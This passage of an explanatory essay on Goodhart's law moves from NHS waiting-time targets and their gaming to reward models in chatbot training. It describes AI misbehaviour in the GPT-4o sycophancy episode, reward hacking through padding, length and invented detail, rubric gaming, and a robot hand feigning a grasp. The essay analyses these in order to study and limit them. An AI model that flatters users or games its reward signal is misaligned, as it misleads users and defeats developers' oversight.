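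Starting at five and five also assumes that staff had the balance right before the reward. Gruber and colleagues' results suggest that emergency doctors had given too little weight to speed. If so, a reward can correct that mistake, at least until doctors give speed too much weight.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

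- *Regressional*: a score is partly luck, so picking the highest score also picks good luck. The ambulance service with the best figures this year will probably do a little worse next year.
- *Extremal*: a link that holds over the usual range breaks down at extreme values. Shorter emergency visits may be better up to a point, but a department that got its average down to ten minutes would hardly be examining anyone. (Chatbots that train too hard on a learned reward can run into the same trouble.)
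- *Causal*: the score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal. If well-staffed hospitals have both short waits and few deaths, cutting waits without adding staff may save nobody.
- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own exploit the score, as managers did when they altered response times.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Auditing can catch altered times, but it doesn't correct for luck. Analysts can reduce the effect of luck by shrinking extreme scores towards the average, as they do with teachers' scores. The causal problem requires evidence about what happens when someone changes the wait itself, which Gruber and colleagues supplied.

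### Coming to want the score

In all these theories, people know what they want and treat the score as a means to it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that the score can replace the original aim. In what Nguyen calls *value capture*, someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to pursue the simplified version. A person who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about steps instead. Nguyen objects that such people let an institution decide what matters to them, using a number it chose for its own needs, such as easy comparison across thousands of people.

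There are signs of such capture in the NHS. Inspectors found a common view in ambulance services that saving a patient after arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues said staff referred to patients by how long they had been in the department. But staff may talk this way because their managers punish them for missing the target, while what they privately want hasn't changed. To tell capture from pressure, a researcher would have to see whether staff kept trying to meet the target after the punishment stopped.

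A more serious criticism is that the simple value is sometimes better than the values it replaces. Nguyen's account is most persuasive when the person's earlier values were better than the number. Emergency doctors surely had richer aims than meeting a four-hour limit, yet patients were more likely to survive when the limit constrained their doctors. A doctor who came to care about the clock for its own sake might have served stroke patients better than one who weighed everything case by case. Nguyen could reply that such a doctor would not notice when speed began to harm patients, as it did at the eye clinic. That seems right, so someone should keep watching the results, but it does not follow that doctors should ignore the clock.

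### Making targets harder to game

Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording not only ambulance response times but also how many ambulances carry defibrillators and how many cardiac arrest patients regain a pulse. If response times improved but the number of patients regaining a pulse didn't, there would be reason to check how the service had achieved its times. This works because a pulse is hard to fake and close to the real goal. Simply adding measures is less useful. The star ratings drew on about 50 targets and indicators, yet a study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care. Bevan and Hood take Holmström and Milgrom to imply that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

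Another way to limit gaming is to leave people unsure exactly how they will be measured. Bevan and Hood propose publishing the procedure in advance and the details only afterwards, much as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Their most striking argument for secrecy concerns Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of past death records showed that it would have identified him in 1988, but he would probably have kept the number of deaths below the check's threshold if he had known it.

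Secrecy also has drawbacks. An ambulance service cannot use a hidden target to decide what to improve, and the teachers in Houston went to court because they could not check the scores that threatened their jobs. Concealing when and where a check will happen seems more defensible than concealing the standard itself. Changing the measures from time to time also makes gaming harder, but it interrupts the series of figures needed to see whether the service is improving.

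Auditing the data is the least controversial remedy, but England neglected it. Inspectors reported the altered ambulance times in 2003, but control-room staff in Wiltshire, one of the worst offenders, changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to check, because they too wanted good figures. Auditors therefore need to be independent of whoever takes credit for the results. In 2026 The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* quoted a Nuffield Trust researcher who warned that "data cleaning" can make it look as if the NHS is delivering more care than it is. Removing patients who no longer need treatment is legitimate, but outsiders still can't tell how much of a fall in the waiting list comes from this.

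The eye clinic would have passed an audit, and its figures may have been accurate. To discover that kind of harm, somebody has to visit and talk to the staff. Bevan and Hood point out that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off from an employee. The very high death rates at the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol in the 1990s would not have lowered the hospital's star rating, but Bevan and Hood think a visit might have exposed the problem, as staff were distressed by what was happening.

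Inspections are expensive, and inspectors can miss things or be too lenient. Their results are also a poor basis for league tables, because two inspectors may judge the same ward differently. Some reformers would rather remove the pressure, since people have little reason to game a figure that carries no penalty. Bevan and Hamblin respond that Scotland published hospitals' clinical results for years in a form designed not to embarrass anyone, and hospital staff rarely used them.

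## Training chatbots on a model of human approval

Scottish hospitals could ignore their published results because nothing depended on them, but every change made to a chatbot in this kind of training depends on a score. The chatbot writes answers, a second program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train the second program, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

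The score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. Either proxy can fail, and the stability condition is unusually hard to meet because training systematically searches for whatever raises the score.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

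> P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

The Rasch model of exam questions uses the same curve, with the question's difficulty in place of the second answer's score. An answer that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, developers fit the reward model by minimising the sum, over all recorded choices, of

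> log(1 + e^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))).

A choice adds 0.13 to this sum if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The reward model scores an answer from the text of the question and answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

The developers then train the chatbot to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They usually measure this change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which grows as the probabilities of the chatbot's answers move away from the original model's. A simpler technique, *best-of-n*, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes *n* answers to a question, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

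### What the formula takes for granted

The formula puts all raters on one scale. Halpern and colleagues point out that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. The formula also requires consistent choices, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might prefer the first answer to the second because it is more accurate, the second to the third because it is shorter, and the third to the first because it is friendlier.

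Even perfectly consistent raters can approve of the wrong thing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. In that case the validity condition failed before anyone fitted a reward model.

The units are a less obvious problem. As with exam scores, equal differences in points need not mean equal differences in anything people care about. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Suppose 95 per cent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 60 per cent prefer one without a dangerous error in medical advice, because many don't notice the error. The formula gives a gap of 2.9 points in the first case and 0.4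 in the second, so correcting the spelling raises the score about seven times as much as correcting the advice.

### When raters disagree

Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
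| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the last column. This is the order given by the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A.

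This result can be defended, since nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. But developers who use the standard formula get the Borda count whether or not they meant to choose it.

The scores also depend on which other answers were compared, whereas a rod's length doesn't change when another rod is removed. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher score. Raters could exploit this. If the 60 who prefer A falsely claimed to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have this kind of incentive to misreport what they think.

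Sometimes no scores fit the group, because raters who are each consistent can still form a circle as a group, as the councillors did over the library, the pool and the park. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three raters and three answers, where the formula's best fit gives every answer the same score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no other form of reward model can represent a circle either.

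A choice between two answers also leaves out how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Asking for ratings instead would record some of the difference in how much students care, but only if a point stood for the same strength of preference for every student.

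Reward models can hide disagreement even more than the theory implies. When raters are evenly split between two answers, the model should give both similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gaps between scores were instead similar to those for answers on which raters agreed, even when the training data included every rater's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer. In a test on data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, a wide range identified answers on which the two aims conflicted. Lowering those answers' scores made the model much less likely to favour harmful ones.

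### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the updated model overly flattering and agreeable. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

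OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the chatbot used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

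Suppose, for example, that a frank answer gets 8 points from the primary signal and 4 from the thumbs, while a flattering answer gets 7 and 6. The frank answer has the higher total as long as the thumbs count for less than half as much as the primary signal. Above that weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, although neither signal has changed.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of the evaluations that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance because the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly measured the same approval that the training had just rewarded. It had no metric that could reveal flattery in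 the way that sessions per user can reveal bad search results at Bing.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. The company had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it launched the model because users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that no single default personality could suit all 500 million weekly users.

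Both accounts come from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and neither reports an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let testers' judgements block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

### How selection favours error

Developers can test for known errors such as rewarding flattery, but a reward model also makes many errors that nobody has noticed, and the highest-scoring answers tend to benefit from them. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, where quality and error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average result of choosing the highest-scoring answer.

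| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Half of every gain is error. In general, Gao and colleagues show, the quality to expect is the score multiplied by

> Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

the same factor that analysts use to shrink teachers' value-added scores. Anyone who takes the score at face value will be disappointed. But quality keeps improving as the choice widens, so this kind of error is no reason to stop.

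### Thin tails and heavy tails

The mild result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If errors are normally distributed, large ones become rare very fast. An answer that scores 6 could have a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are far more common than one extreme value.

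If the error instead has a heavy tail, with large errors becoming rare only in proportion to the cube of their size, an error of 6 is only eight times as rare as an error of 3. A quality of 3 is still about 90 times as rare as a quality of 0. An answer with a quality of 0 and an error of 6 is therefore about 11 times as likely as one with a quality of 3 and an error of 3. Very high scores then usually come from ordinary answers with huge errors.

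In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results, both assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, selecting ever higher scores raises quality without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavier than quality's, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to what it was before selection.

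The penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this. A chatbot can raise its average score by 1 by giving an answer that scores 1,000 once in every thousand responses, and this changes its behaviour so little that the penalty is almost zero. If some answers score even higher, it can give them even less often for the same gain.

A high correlation between score and quality does not guarantee that selecting the top-scoring answers is safe either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how selective one can safely be when errors have a heavy tail. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, their rough rule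 implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 would remain informative until selection reached about one answer in 50 billion.

Quality can fall below its starting point when errors favour bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a chatbot with three possible answers. Two have a 49 per cent chance each, with acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a 2 per cent chance and an acceptability of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest score. Best-of-*n* gives the following results in this example.

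| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because the score ranks the two common answers correctly, but more selection does harm because the rare answer is then almost certain to turn up.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between errors and quality in general. In one of their cases, large errors go with low quality, and raising the score drives quality to its minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. Normally distributed errors are usually safer, but the paper's formula implies that raising the score still lowers quality if the errors vary more than quality does and are strongly negatively correlated with it.

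Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors therefore matters, and the evidence so far is limited but reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, whose scores mostly looked thin-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found none that scored high enough to outweigh the penalty. Thin-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are thin-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

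### The first systematic curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how quality changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and compared the proxy and gold scores at each stage.

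The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

> best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
>
> reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* describes how quickly quality rises at first and *β* how strongly it then declines. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. In the first formula the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from, and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. The researchers had found the best-of-*n* formula using no more than 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

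Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data. Independent normal errors cannot cause the fall, because they only slow the improvement.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one. This may not hold for current systems, since Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that more capable ones might break the pattern. Their curves also do not measure any gap between what raters choose and what people want,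 because the gold model was correct by definition.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality rises and then falls with these methods too, and that the second formula fits them well.

### What later studies add

The 2022 curves did not show clearly how the number of comparisons affects the safe amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the greatest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

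> √(the smaller of *K* and log *M*).

Optimising beyond about log *M* therefore does not help further and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, extra data also helps surprisingly little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) by only 40 per cent. Experiments over this range again used a large reward model in place of people. The best gain closely followed the predicted curve, even when random noise had reversed a third of the choices.

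Quality does not always fall as far as it did in 2022. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. By the end, between 41 and 66 per cent of the rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. The gold score levelled off without falling much, which they attribute to the penalty.

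They also found that the harm depends on which answers each reward model scores highly. They built reward models on two families of open language models, Qwen and Llama, using the same human-style comparisons and matching the two for accuracy. Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen version gave high scores to confident detail, and the Llama version to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The table shows the results for ordinary factual questions and for questions about studies, towns and companies that do not exist.

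| Language model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before this training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

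Two reward models that agreed with the comparisons equally often produced opposite faults. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is little help in predicting what will happen when training pushes a chatbot towards the highest scores. The models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, so the percentages themselves may not hold for larger models.

### Stopping, averaging and auditing

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, and Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect. Stopping early is a version of Neth's advice to pursue a proxy only until things get worse. Developers have trouble telling when that happens, because the proxy's score usually keeps rising. They need a second measure they trust more, or a rule of thumb such as the one based on the number of comparisons.

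They can also collect new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds raises the final quality in proportion to log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows the problem, with diminishing returns.

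Another remedy is to average several reward models. If quality and error have equal variance, half of a high score is error. Averaging four models with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so quality accounts for 80 per cent of the score. But reward models trained on the same text tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all four, quality accounts for only 62 per cent. Aouad and colleagues cite a paper which found that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

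Wang and colleagues tested the kind of audit that the English health service neglected. For a random share of answers, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score had been much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, which worked barely better than no checks. Real developers have no gold model, so each audit would require careful human judgement or a much better grader.

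### Rubrics and their gaps

Many developers now replace general approval with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for a particular question. A rubric for a medical question might include naming the likely cause and advising when to see a doctor. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. People can read and dispute a rubric, which they can't do with the numbers inside a reward model.

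Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak or a strong grader, and compared the grades with those of a panel of three leading models. Under the weak grader, the score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 per cent under the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent under the strong one. The weak grader's typical mistakes were to accept half of a two-part requirement or to credit a claim that the answer only implied.

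The rubric remained flawed even with a stronger grader. The panel compared the model trained under the strong grader with the original model on medical questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78 per cent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

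The likely reason is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9 per cent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. The rubrics therefore fail the completeness condition, and careful grading cannot fix that. The evidence is limited because the judges were also language models and each setting had only one training run.

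Researchers are testing several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the list the model trains on keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training, based on how much the model's writing changes when it is given the rubric. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score did not indicate when to stop.

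### Results that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers do not need a model of approval. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training on such checks as highly effective, and AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where these checks are available. Flattery and padding do not help code pass a test. In three public series of models, Wang and colleagues found that headings, lists and similar formatting became more common during training on preferences, then stayed level during training on checkable results.

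A check can still be a proxy. Code may pass every test and fail on the next input, and a correct final answer may come from faulty reasoning. Proof-checking software is much stricter, because it accepts only valid proofs. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended and decide which theorems are worth proving.

The pattern of progress fits Cho's view that optimisation applies only where people can specify and measure the objective precisely. Developers use similar methods for conversation and for code, and the methods work best where outputs can be checked most reliably. Other factors may also have contributed, such as the large amount of written mathematics and code to learn from and companies' strong commercial reasons to automate programming. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite evidence that models can improve substantially even when the reward signal is spurious,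 which makes it harder to attribute all of the gain to the checks.

The same history also shows that the set of measurable tasks can grow. Checking a mathematical proof once required expert readers, but a computer can now check one written in a formal language. Rubrics extend partial checking to medicine and science. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality on a seven-point scale from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell in both fields, but better graders and rubrics might turn the loss into a gain.

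Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, quoted in Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The essay accepts that such a signal may exist for one person, but doubts that anyone could find it, and doubts even more that one signal could serve many people who value different things.

The second doubt is harder to resolve with better checks, because neither the 60 raters who preferred A nor the 40 who preferred B made a mistake that a grader could catch. Even if a reward model predicted every student's choice perfectly, its developers would still have to decide how much weight to give a poor student's need for the Pell Grant against everyone else's slight impatience.
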